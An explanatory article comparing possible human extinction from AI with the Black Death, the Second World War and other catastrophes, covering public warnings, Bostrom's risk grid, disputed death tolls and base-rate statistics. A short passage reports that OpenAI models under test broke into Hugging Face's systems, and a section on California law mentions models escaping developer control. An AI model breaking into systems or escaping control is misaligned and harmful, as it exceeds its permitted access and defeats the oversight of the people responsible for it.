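# Comparing existential risk from AI with the Black Death, the Second World War and other historical catastrophes

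## What the comparison sets side by side

Some people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) believe it could cause human extinction. To convey the scale of that outcome, they and their listeners compare it with the worst events on record, especially the Black Death and the Second World War. Historians can study those events, but an AI catastrophe on that scale has never happened and may never happen. Philosophers, risk analysts and AI researchers disagree about whether the past events help in judging the possible one. They also disagree about whether human extinction would be a larger disaster of the same kind or a different kind of event.

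### Two public warnings

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to prioritise reducing "the risk of extinction from AI", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to entire societies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed. The organisers kept the statement short deliberately. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they explained that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and said they hoped a succinct text would "open up discussion". The brevity also allowed people to sign who might have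 disagreed about how likely extinction was or how soon it might come.

The sentence puts three dangers on one list of priorities without comparing their size. The headline of the center's press release went further, describing the risk of extinction from AI as "on Scale with Nuclear War". One can accept the sentence and doubt the headline, since a government might reasonably give equal priority to a large, likely danger and a much larger but unlikely one. Pandemics and nuclear war are also kinds of hazard rather than particular events. A reader may well think of the Black Death as an example of a pandemic, and the Second World War is the only war in which anyone has used nuclear weapons. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, made his own historical comparison when he called for the conversations that "nuclear scientists were having before the creation of the atomic bomb".

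On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want, agreed with him in public. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He also said he thinks the risk from present models is low, according to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*. He fears superintelligence, AI that surpasses even the sharpest human minds, which could arise once AI systems improve themselves.

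Coxon gave a deadline of around 2030, and Hubinger gave 2036. Press accounts blurred the difference. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (L.A. Times, 2026) attaches the 10% to "this decade" in its opening summary but keeps Hubinger's "within the next decade" in the body. Six years is a long time in a field that moves this fast, and a person could believe one forecast without the other.

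Coxon made a sweeping comparison when he wrote that "No other human activity poses this level of danger." War is a human activity, so the sentence ranks AI above it. But neither man named a past catastrophe in the posts that Hindustan Times quotes, and much of the history came from the replies. The L.A. Times reported that optimists pointed to nuclear power, the population explosion, computer hackers and the Y2K bug (the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began), and argued that most doomsday scenarios did not play out because people fixed the problems as they emerged. The disasters on that list mostly didn't happen, while the Black Death and the Second World War did, so whoever chooses the examples settles a good part of the argument in advance.

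A milder version of the same reply concerned an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models being tested broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Coxon and Hubinger saw such break-ins as early signs of a possible catastrophe, while others saw a faster form of a computer-security problem that people have fought for decades. They therefore disagreed even about which past events to compare with the present.

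### The plague and the war

The Black Death was an epidemic of plague, a disease caused by the bacterium *Yersinia pestis*. Fleas carried the bacterium between rodents and people, and people with infected lungs could also pass it directly to others. The epidemic broke out around the Black Sea in 1346. Ships took it to Constantinople, Alexandria and Sicily in 1347, and by 1353 it had crossed most of Europe, the Middle East and North Africa and reached deep into Russia. It did not reach the Americas or Australia. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) repeats the estimate that about a third of Europe's people died. Physicians did not know the cause and had no cure. The first wave ended on its own, but plague came back in the 1360s and at intervals for centuries.

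The Second World War began in Europe on 1 September 1939, when Germany invaded Poland, but Japan had been fighting a full-scale war against China since 1937. Germany's attack on the Soviet Union and Japan's attack on the United States, both in 1941, joined these conflicts into one war across much of Europe, East Asia, North Africa and the Pacific. Tens of millions of people, most of them civilians, died from fighting, bombardment, hunger, disease and deliberate murder, including the Nazi genocide of about six million Jews. Germany surrendered in May 1945. Japan surrendered that summer, after the United States had dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki and the Soviet Union had entered the war against it. Governments started and ended the war, which nobody could have done with the plague.

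### Catastrophe, extinction and Bostrom's grid

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of what its future could have been, and existential risk is the chance of one happening. Human extinction is one form of existential catastrophe, and a permanent worldwide tyranny would be another. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, is talking about extinction. "It really is about literally everyone on the planet dying," he says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*.

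A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors. Authors set the threshold in different places. Grey and Segerie, who write of "catastrophic risks", set it at disasters that affect roughly 10% of the world's population and allow eventual recovery. One of their examples is the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people, or about 3% to 6% of a world population of some 1.8 billion. It qualifies because their definition counts everyone affected, not only those killed. The Second World War likewise disrupted the lives of far more than a tenth of humanity but killed far less than a tenth.

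The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the distinction between existential and lesser risks its best-known form. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorts risks by scope, meaning how large a group is exposed, and by intensity, meaning how badly the event would affect that group. A group can recover from an endurable event or find ways to cope with it. A terminal event annihilates the group or cripples it irreversibly. Three levels of scope and two of intensity make six cells, for which he gives these examples:

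| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom defines the bottom right cell as any outcome that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". "Earth-originating intelligent life" is slightly broader than "humanity", which could matter with AI, because a machine that survived human extinction might itself count as intelligent life from Earth. Bostrom still lists a badly programmed superintelligence that annihilates humankind among his extinction scenarios.

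Bostrom puts a world war fought with conventional weapons in the global endurable cell, because humanity could eventually recover, and adds that such a war could be a local terminal risk for persecuted peoples. The Second World War fits both descriptions. It also produced a risk that belongs in the last cell. Some scientists had worried that the first atomic explosion, in July 1945, might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because in his view a risk depends on what people have reason to believe at the time.

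Whether the Black Death counts as global depends on the definition. In Bostrom's 2002 paper, a global risk is one that affects the whole of humankind, so the plague was strictly local, because it reached parts of three continents but missed the Americas and Australia. Bostrom later enlarged the grid, and in the version that Grey and Segerie reproduce, "global" also includes events that affect a large part of the human population, as the plague did. He first describes intensity as how badly each individual would fare, but a disease that kills one person and spares the neighbour has no single value on that measure. He goes on to apply intensity to the population as a whole, and in that sense the plague was endurable, because the societies it struck survived.

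Both events therefore fall in the left-hand column, "endurable", and human extinction falls in the right. The grid separates them by what is left afterwards and makes few other distinctions. A thinner ozone layer is in the same cell as the Second World War, and so would be a plague that killed nine people in ten, if the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom says explicitly that "endurable" does not mean acceptable or minor.

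### How bad, how likely and how well known

Bostrom treats probability as a third dimension, separate from the other two. Everyday comparisons mix the three. Someone who calls AI a greater danger than the Black Death may mean that the worst outcome would kill more people. That is true by the definition of extinction, but it doesn't help anyone decide how worried to be. Or they may mean that AI is a graver threat now than plague was to a person living in 1346. That claim is about likelihood as well as harm, and it needs a different kind of evidence.

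The Black Death and the Second World War happened, so the remaining question about likelihood is how often events like them occur. Historians dispute the details of both, but they have burial grounds, tax rolls, army records and witnesses as evidence. Extinction through AI would by definition kill everyone, but nobody knows how likely it is. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports estimates ranging from 99.99%, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, to the view of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, that such an outcome is far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton gives 10% to 20% but says that anyone who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess". The estimates also do not all refer to the same thing. Some of the people in Scribner's account use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss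 of human control over society. An estimate for this wider set of outcomes cannot be used in place of Hubinger's, which is about everyone dying.

That leaves room for several positions on what the comparison is worth:

- Some hold that extinction lies at the far end of the same scale as past catastrophes, so that one can weigh the number of deaths by their probability and compare the results.
- Others doubt that past events can reveal the odds of an outcome without precedent.
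- For the philosopher Derek Parfit and those who follow him, extinction differs in kind, because it takes away all the generations that would have come later.
- Defenders of a person-affecting view answer that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway, so people who are never born lose nothing.

Some critics reject the forecasts themselves. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim, and that otherwise it comes to resemble a religious argument.

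### A new danger beside familiar ones

In the week of Coxon's resignation, Broad and Metz discussed AI alongside other threats, including asteroids, pandemics, thermonuclear war, climate change and a sudden ice age, in the New York Times article *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?* Citing scientists and policy experts, they wrote that the problem lies less in the threats than in "the innate human difficulty of putting them into perspective". James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told them: "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones." For example, he said, people wrongly think flying is more dangerous than riding in a car because they fly less often. He said AI causes great social concern because it is unfamiliar, poorly understood and outside people's perceived control.

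This explains why AI frightens people, but not whether it frightens them too much. The example of cars and planes gives little help with that question. Analysts can show that fear of flying is misplaced because both kinds of travel have long accident records, which let anyone compare deaths per mile. Extinction has no such record. Bostrom starts from much the same observation as Hammitt but reaches a different conclusion. He argues that human intuitions about risk developed through trial and error with recurring hazards, including world wars and plague, which were all "mere ripples" for the species as a whole. If so, people may well be too calm about a danger that allows no second attempt.

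The article shows how uncertain these judgments are. Broad and Metz report that knowledgeable scientists rate the threat of a pandemic that would wipe out most human life as "low, if not zero", and they cite the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, whose 2020 book *The Precipice* put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a pandemic at one in 30 over a hundred years, which is far from zero. That figure is Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics. For natural pandemics, such as the Black Death, he gave one in 10,000.

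Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, offered the reporters a simpler comparison. Asked to choose between an AI that escapes a laboratory and kills millions and a virus that does the same, he called it "no contest" and said the virus was the worry. The harm is equal in both cases, so only their likelihood is in question. But both disasters would leave billions of people alive, whereas Coxon and Hubinger were talking about human extinction.

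Hammitt's rule that familiarity breeds tolerance also does not easily explain the alarm among AI researchers, since people who work on these systems every day should be among the calmest. Zack Korman, a founder of the AI security company Embroidery who knew the early movement at Oxford, suggested to Broad and Metz that many of them are instead used to the story of AI doom, which has been told for more than a decade, and now "interpret all events in light of" it. He may be right about some of them, but that does not settle whether the story is true.

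## How the size of a catastrophe is measured

Most comparisons of catastrophes start with the number of people who died. This measure counts every life equally, but it doesn't account for how many people were alive at the time. About 450 million people lived on Earth in 1346, so a disaster that killed that many people then would have ended humanity. Today the same number of deaths would leave more than 7.8 billion survivors.

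The share killed, which is deaths divided by the world population when the event began, shows how close an event came to killing everyone. But the world now has about 18 times as many people as in 1346, so one death then adds as much to this measure as 18 deaths today, which anyone who thinks all deaths matter equally will find hard to accept. A worldwide share can also hide the destruction of a whole community. The Nazi genocide killed about two in every three Jews in Europe, but only about 0.3% of the world's people.

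### Estimates of the Black Death

Researchers disagree widely about what share of humanity the Black Death killed. Toby Ord gives 5% to 14% in *The Precipice*, Fabiano gives about 10% in *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe?*, and Jacob Steinhardt gives 27.2% in *Base Rates for Catastrophe*. The highest death toll on Wikipedia would be 44% of humanity, which Fabiano considers nearly impossible. For a world population of 450 million, these shares range from about 23 million to almost 200 million deaths.

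Fabiano's figure is the sum of three parts, and only the part for Europe rests on much evidence. He takes a third of Europeans to have died, or about 5.5% of the world population. He adds 1.5% by assuming that all of the Middle East and North Africa lost a third of its people, as one expert estimates for Egypt and Syria. He has almost no records for Asia, so he assumes that the plague struck only China, at half the European rate, which adds 3%. Without plague in China, the total drops from about 10% to 7%. If 60% of Europeans died instead of a third, with the other parts unchanged, it rises to about 14%.

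Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, took death tolls from Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics and other disasters rather than working region by region. He divided each toll by the world population at the start of the event. His figure of 122 million plague deaths is, to the nearest million, the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of 75 million and 200 million. Those are the ends of a widely repeated range, so his figure is probably a midpoint between other people's guesses. He concedes in the published version, *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, that many historical numbers "are based on guesswork".

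A death toll of 122 million is hard to account for. On the generous assumptions that Europe had 100 million inhabitants and lost 60% of them, and that the Middle East and North Africa lost a third of theirs, about 67 million people died in those regions. The other 55 million would have to have died in parts of Asia and Africa for which historians have almost no evidence.

Even in Europe, governments did not record deaths by cause during the Black Death, so historians infer the toll from documents written for other purposes. Saloni Dattani, a global health researcher, describes the difficulties in *Measuring the Black Death*. In England, historians look at how often dioceses replaced their parish priests, which suggests that between 40% and 73% of the priests died. This could overstate the toll in the wider population, because some priests resigned or fled, and those who stayed may have died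 more often than their parishioners, since they visited the sick and lived beside grain stores that attracted rats. The records also miss some deaths, because a priest and his successor sometimes both died before anyone recorded the replacement.

Tax lists raise other problems. The Tuscan town of San Gimignano listed its people for a salt tax in 1350, and comparing that list with one from 1332 implies that the plague killed 52% to 60% of the population. This holds only if the population had stayed level until the plague came, and if households did not hide servants from the collector or claim that older children were under seven and so exempt.

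Dattani reports that economists have estimated that the Black Death killed 38.75% of the population of Western Europe, though the decimal places don't mean the estimate is accurate. For Europe as a whole, the historian John Aberth estimates 51% to 58%, and Ole Benedictow more than 60%. Our World in Data, a research website, uses 50% to 60% in its timeline of pandemics. People had commonly believed that the plague killed a quarter to a third of Western Europeans, according to Gavi's *Book Review* of a recent global history of the plague.

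### Testing the European figures with pollen

Historians have the best records of the Black Death for parts of England, France, Italy and the Netherlands, and often for towns, although at least three-quarters of the people in every European region lived in the countryside. They have applied the death rates from those places to regions with little or no evidence. Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022), in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity*, used pollen to test this practice.

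They reasoned that medieval farming needed many workers. If half the people in a region had died, the survivors would have grown much less grain, and shrubs and trees would have spread over the abandoned fields. Lake beds and bogs preserve pollen in layers, so researchers can tell roughly what grew nearby in each period. The team gathered 1,634 samples from 261 sites in 19 present-day countries and compared the century before the plague with the century after it. They checked the method on southern Sweden, where other evidence points to a steep decline, and on Poland, where historians have documented growth. In both places the pollen results matched records of a tax that people paid to the pope.

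Grain farming fell sharply in parts of Scandinavia, France, western Germany, Greece and central Italy. In much of central and eastern Europe, and in Ireland and Iberia, it held steady or expanded, which is very hard to reconcile with the loss of half the population. Izdebski and colleagues conclude that the Black Death devastated some regions and had little or no effect on others.

The researchers do not estimate a death toll, because pollen records cannot provide one. The records have an average resolution of 58 years, too coarse to cleanly separate the outbreak of 1347–1352 from the plagues that followed. The researchers also had too few sites to include central and northern England or the Low Countries, which historians know well from documents. If later plagues caused part of the decline, the first outbreak killed fewer people than the pollen suggests, so the coarse dating does not support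 the high estimates. The study gives good reason to doubt any figure of 50% or more for the whole continent.

### Which regions and which years

The plague of the 1340s may not have struck Asia's largest populations at all. Many historians assumed that it ravaged China and India before it reached the Black Sea. Muhammed Omar and Nahyan Fancy trace that story to a single rhymed tale, written by the poet Ibn al-Wardi in Aleppo in 1348–49, in which plague is a trickster who roams from land to land. The University of Exeter's *Myths about rapid spread of the Black Death* explains that later historians took the tale for fact. A search of the surviving sources found no serious epidemic in fourteenth-century India and no specific evidence of plague among China's many troubles in that century. Asia may still have suffered badly, since gaps in the record could hide an epidemic. But little evidence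 supports the 3% that Fabiano adds for China, and much less supports another 55 million deaths.

The usual dates for the Black Death, given in *The Four Black Deaths* (Green 2021) as 1346 to 1353, are also open to dispute. Chinese medical writings suggest that plague may have struck northern China in the early thirteenth century, more than a hundred years earlier. In *Putting Asia on the Black Death Map*, Green (2023) takes this evidence seriously but notes that a genetic study published in *Nature* dates the burst of new plague strains to the early fourteenth century. If the Chinese outbreaks belong to the same pandemic, the death toll rises, but the event lasts more than a century instead of seven years, and it is no longer obvious which year's population to use when calculating the share of people killed.

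### Estimates of the Second World War

Most estimates for the Second World War lie between 60 million and 75 million deaths. Many countries had censuses and army records by then, and nobody seriously disputes that the world had about 2.3 billion people. Steinhardt's main table has 70 million deaths, or 3.1% of the world's population, while an older table in the same draft has 91 million, or 4.0%. The highest of these figures is about one and a half times the lowest, compared with almost nine times for the plague.

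Much of the variation in estimates of the Second World War's death toll comes from deaths the war caused indirectly. Fighting, bombing and murder killed roughly 50 to 56 million people, and war-related famine and disease killed an estimated 19 to 28 million more. It is often hard to decide which famines to attribute to the war. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people in British India, far from most of the fighting, after the war had cut off rice imports from Burma and driven up prices.

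The Soviet Union and China together account for more than half of all deaths in the Second World War, so revisions to their figures affect the total most. Soviet authorities long put their country's losses at 20 million, while the Russian government now uses 26.6 million. China's toll depends heavily on whether the war is dated from 1937 or 1939. Steinhardt's older table lists the war between China and Japan separately, with 20 million deaths from 1937 to 1945, and adding that figure to the one for the world war would probably count many people twice.

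### The two events and extinction side by side

The table compares both events with the death of all 8.3 billion people now alive. It has two rows for the Black Death because no single estimate is widely accepted. The last column gives the number of people who would die today if an event killed the same share of the world's population.

| Event | Deaths | Share killed | Same share of 8.3 billion |
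|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death, using Fabiano's share | 45 million | 10% | 830 million |
| Black Death, Steinhardt | 122 million | 27.2% | 2.3 billion |
| Second World War, Steinhardt | 70 million | 3.1% | 260 million |
| Death of everyone now alive | 8.3 billion | 100% | 8.3 billion |

If the plague killed 10% of humanity, it killed 25 million fewer people than the war but more than three times as large a share. If it killed 27.2%, it killed both more people and a larger share. The plague's death toll exceeds the war's only if the plague killed more than about 16% of humanity, which is above Ord's entire range. Its share is larger on every estimate, since even Ord's lowest figure for the plague, 5%, is higher than the highest figure for the war, 4.0%. The Black Death was therefore worse than the Second World War by share of humanity killed, but it is doubtful whether it killed more people.

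The choice of measure also affects how much larger extinction looks than past catastrophes. If the Black Death killed 10% of the world's population, the death of everyone alive today would be about 184 times as large by number of deaths, but ten times as large by share of population. Writers can therefore use the same facts to make extinction seem beyond comparison, by citing the count, or to show that humanity has already come part of the way to it, by citing the share.

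The last column makes old disasters easier to imagine, but it does not predict how many people they would kill today. Plague would not kill 830 million people now, because antibiotics can treat it.

### Speed, years of life and money

Deaths per year give some idea of how fast a disaster moves and how little time people have to respond. By Steinhardt's figures, the plague killed about 17 million people a year, the war about 12 million, and the influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 about 20 million, or 41 million in total. These rates measure duration by subtracting the first year from the last. If one instead counts every calendar year in which people were dying, the plague ranks first, so the ranking is not very reliable.

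An annual average also obscures the worst periods, especially in long events. In Steinhardt's older table, the Mongol conquests killed 41 million people, or 9.3% of the world's population, over two centuries. That averages about 200,000 a year, although the deaths surely came in bursts. He leaves the conquests off his main list, which includes only events that lasted less than ten years and killed at least 1% of humanity.

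Public-health researchers often count years of life lost, the years that each person who died could otherwise have expected to live. A soldier who dies at 20 adds far more to this total than a patient who dies at 80. A historian could attempt the sum for the Second World War, but for the Black Death it would be mostly guesswork, because the tax and church records leave out so many women and children. The measure also gives less weight to a death where lives are short, so a Florentine who died at 30 in 1348 would count for less than an Italian who died at 30 today. If everyone now alive died, and they had 40 years ahead of them on average, the loss would be about 330 billion years, not counting the lives of people not yet born.

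Disasters rank differently again when measured by economic loss. The plague left houses, tools and fields in place, while the war destroyed whole cities along with the people in them. Dattani describes crops rotting and building work stopping in the plague years, but also higher wages afterwards and survivors moving into the jobs and houses of the dead. Income per person could therefore rise even after half a town had died. Measuring loss in money also gives more weight to disasters in rich places, where there is more expensive property to lose. The measure makes no sense for extinction, since nobody would be left to own anything or set a price.

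### Logarithmic scales

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist who studied the causes of war, measured wars by the logarithm of the number killed, in the way that seismologists grade earthquakes. On his scale,

magnitude = log₁₀(deaths)

so each step up means ten times as many deaths. A war that kills 1,000 people has magnitude 3 and one that kills a million has magnitude 6. The Second World War, with 70 million deaths, comes to 7.8.

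The same formula works for other disasters, and errors in the death toll change the result little. The Black Death's toll has long been disputed, but the plague scores 7.7 with 45 million deaths and 8.1 with 122 million, a difference of less than half a step. This suits Richardson's purpose, which was to compare hundreds of conflicts of very different sizes, many of them poorly recorded.

The scale can mislead when it is used to judge extinction. The death of all 8.3 billion people has a magnitude of 9.9, about two steps above the Second World War. The American Civil War, which killed more than 600,000 people, is about two steps below the Second World War. The two gaps look the same on the scale, even though humanity survived both wars and would not survive the larger event. The scale also has no fixed point for extinction. Its magnitude would have been 8.7 in 1346 and has risen as the population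 has grown.

### Expected deaths

All these measures apply to events that have happened or that someone imagines happening. To compare a past event with a mere possibility, analysts often use expected deaths, the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone:

0.01 × 8.3 billion = 83 million expected deaths

The expected death toll from AI-caused extinction is its probability multiplied by the world population, about 8.3 billion. A probability of 0.84% gives about 70 million expected deaths, the toll of the Second World War. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% gives between 830 million and 1.7 billion, while one chance in a million gives 8,300, fewer than die in many earthquakes.

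Multiplying the size of a possible disaster by its probability keeps people from ignoring unlikely disasters or treating them as certain, as they otherwise tend to do. Insurers and safety regulators use much the same method for fires and floods.

The figure of 83 million deaths is an average of only two possible outcomes, one in which nobody dies from this cause and one in which everyone does. Averages work well for insurers because they cover thousands of houses and can use the surplus from good years to pay claims in bad ones. After human extinction, there would be no later years in which to make up the loss.

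A disaster certain to kill 83 million people and a 1% chance of killing everyone have the same expected deaths. Given a choice between them, some people would take the gamble because it will most likely kill nobody. Others would accept the certain deaths because humanity would survive. Both groups can agree on the arithmetic, but they care about things it omits, such as whether anyone survives to rebuild and whether there will be later generations.

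The 1% figure also needs a time period, since a 1% risk over ten years is much worse than a 1% risk over a thousand. The calculation above covers only the worst outcome. A full estimate would add the expected deaths from AI disasters that kill thousands or millions, and subtract any deaths that AI might prevent, for example by speeding up medical research.

Many critics object to the probability itself, which is someone's judgement rather than a rate calculated from past cases. Multiplying this guess by an exact population produces a number that looks like a measurement, but a critic can accept the arithmetic and still say that it adds nothing to the guess. Published estimates of the risk differ so much that the expected deaths range from a handful to nearly everyone alive.

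Some philosophers reject the method for another reason, which they call fanaticism. If only the product of probability and size matters, even a very improbable disaster can outweigh any ordinary harm, provided it is large enough. The problem is limited when only present lives are counted, because no event can kill more than 8.3 billion people. It becomes much more serious when people who might live in the future are counted too.

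### What the law calls catastrophic

Lawmakers regulating AI use "catastrophic" for much smaller events. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

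The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things. It might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might escape the control of its developer or user. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before later amendments, set its threshold at 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage.

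Fifty deaths have a magnitude of 1.7 on Richardson's scale. The Second World War killed 1.4 million times as many people. The law's threshold of fifty deaths makes sense because the law has to make large developers publish how they assess and reduce serious dangers while the harm is still small enough to learn from. A duty that applied only when a tenth of humanity was at risk would be of little use to a regulator.

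The word "catastrophe" can cause confusion when it is used across contexts, because definitions differ widely in scale. By Grey and Segerie's threshold, a catastrophe today would have to affect about 830 million people, while a company that reports a catastrophic risk in California may be describing an accident that could injure 60.

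## The view that extinction lies on the same scale as past catastrophes

Some people would estimate the chance of human extinction the way dam engineers estimate the chance of a record flood. The engineers draw a curve through records of how often the river has reached each height, then extend it to heights not yet seen. People who take this view would count past disasters, work out how quickly they become rarer as the share of people killed rises, and extend that curve to extinction. They would then consider how AI changes the estimate.

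In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (December 2023), Jacob Steinhardt argues for starting from history. People usually imagine a danger as a story, as he had done himself with AI. But every added detail makes a story less probable, and stories tend to follow one short chain of causes, while real disasters often have several. Competitive forecasters mostly start with a reference class, which is a set of comparable past cases, and use it to find the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in those cases.

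Steinhardt argues that historical base rates help show which differences between past and present matter, in reply to the objection that the modern world has changed too much for those rates to be informative. People have invented a great many technologies, and by his count none has caused a catastrophe, so AI's novelty alone is a weak reason for alarm. Anyone who thinks AI is more dangerous than earlier inventions has to name the feature that makes it so, which others can then debate.

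### Counting past disasters

Steinhardt used Wikipedia lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters, and slavery and other forced labour. He left out technological disasters because they had killed far fewer people, and genocides because many happened during wars whose tolls already include them.

He found 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of the people alive when they began: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, six cases of forced labour and three natural disasters. (The Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China appears twice, as a war and as a famine.) He then kept only the events that lasted less than ten years and killed at least 1% of humanity. That left 17 wars, famines and epidemics, 11 of which have happened since 1500. Eleven events in 523 years is about two a century, or 2% a year.

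He starts the count at 1500 because earlier records have too many gaps. Catastrophes on the lists seem to become more common in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. Even famines seem to become more common, although better farming should have made them rarer, so he suspects that chroniclers missed many of the older ones. Between 1500 and 1900 the rate looks roughly constant, and two statistical tests found no clear sign of change, but with so few events they could easily have missed a change.

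### One over the share killed

Among events that killed at least 1% of humanity, Steinhardt found that frequency falls roughly as one over the share killed. With *r* for the share, his figures amount to this rule:

events per year that kill at least *r* = 0.0002 ÷ *r*

Under the rule, a disaster that kills ten times the share of humanity happens a tenth as often. It implies 0.02 events a year that kill at least 1% of humanity, and 0.002 a year, or one every 500 years, that kill at least 10%. The chance of an event that kills at least 10% over 25 years is therefore about 5%.

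The published post stops there, but the same rule can be extended to an event that kills 100% of people. It gives 0.0002 such events a year, or about 2% a century. Someone who trusted the curve that far would have an estimate of the risk of extinction from all causes without having to specify how it might happen.

The rule also shows how much disasters of each size add to the long-run death toll. Events that kill between 1% and 10% of humanity would kill, on average,

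0.0002 × ln 10 ≈ 0.046% of humanity a year

or about 3.8 million people a year at today's population. Events that kill between 10% and 100% would add another 3.8 million, because their greater size exactly makes up for their rarity. If one treats everything that the rule places at 100% or above as extinction, that adds 0.02% a year, or 1.7 million. Extinction would then account for less than a fifth of the expected deaths from disasters that kill 1% or more. It would be one serious risk among several, and a government that cared only about people now alive could reasonably spend more on famines and epidemics.

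### How well the rule fits

The rule fits smaller disasters badly. It predicts an event that kills at least 0.1% of humanity every five years, but Steinhardt counted fewer than one a decade. He offers two explanations. Historians may have missed many of the smaller disasters, in which case the rule could still hold for large ones. Or the sizes may follow a log-normal distribution, whose curve falls more and more steeply as size increases. The rule would then overstate the frequency of the largest events, and the estimate of a 2% chance of extinction per century would be too high.

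Few events are large enough to test the rule at its upper end. The worst event since 1500 in Steinhardt's list is the Second World War, at 3.1%. The rate of 0.2% a year for 10% events therefore comes from extending the line, although the post presents it alongside the 1% rate as if both were counted from past events. The rule predicts about one 10% event since 1500, and a process with that average would produce none about a third of the time, so the absence of one doesn't refute the rule.

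The full list, which goes back to 230 BC, contains two events that killed more than 10% of humanity: the Black Death, at 27.2%, and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian, at 14.9%. The rule predicts four or five. Both tolls are disputed, and lower estimates make the fit worse. Fabiano puts the Black Death at about 10% and the Plague of Justinian at 0.6% to 4.4%, even when he includes two centuries of later outbreaks. By his figures, at most one event in two millennia killed a tenth of humanity, a quarter of the rate the rule predicts. His estimate for the 1918 influenza, 0.9%, would also remove that pandemic from the list of 1% events.

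One can also estimate the slope of the curve directly from the list. If frequency falls as one over *rᵃ*, Steinhardt's rule is the case where *a* is 1. The standard method estimates *a* by dividing the number of events by the sum of the natural logarithms of their shares, with each share written as a multiple of 1%. This gives an *a* of about 1.4 for all 17 events and about 2.7 for the 11 since 1500.

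The choice of slope hardly affects estimates for events that kill about 1% of the world's population, but it greatly changes the estimated chance of extinction. If a 1% event has a 2% chance of happening each year, whichever slope is used, then a slope of 1 gives a 2% chance of extinction per century, a slope of 1.4 gives about 0.4%, and a slope of 2.7 gives about one in 100,000. Samples of 11 or 17 events are too small to settle which slope is right. The shallow slopes also depend heavily on two plagues with uncertain death tolls, from a period when only the worst disasters were likely to be recorded.

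The prehistoric population decline possibly caused by the Toba supervolcano is very weak evidence of how often a disaster kills most of humanity within ten years. Steinhardt mentions that the human population may have fallen by 97% after the eruption, some 74,000 years ago, which would put the decline nearer the extinction end of the scale. Fabiano reviewed the genetic evidence and gives a fall of 40% to 90%, outside Africa only. That figure refers to the effective population, meaning the people who passed their genes on. The decline stretched over hundreds of generations, and the volcano may not have caused it.

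### Wars and epidemics

Statisticians have studied wars and epidemics separately, using datasets with many more events. They usually find a power law, in which the chance that an event exceeds a given size falls as a fixed power of that size. When that power is small, the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large events account for much of the total harm.

In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset studied wars between states from 1823 to 2003. A power law fit the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths well. Under this power law, the chance that a war exceeds a given number of battle deaths is inversely proportional to that number raised to the power 0.53, so a war at least ten times as deadly is only 3.4 times as rare. The timing of new wars was also consistent with wars starting independently at a constant rate.

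Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, covered a much longer period, using 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people, including mass killings under Stalin and Mao. To allow for bad records, they repeated the analysis many times, drawing tolls from between the lowest and highest estimates and leaving out some conflicts. The distribution of death tolls still had a heavy tail, which became much lighter only when most of the largest events, such as the two world wars, happened to be left out.

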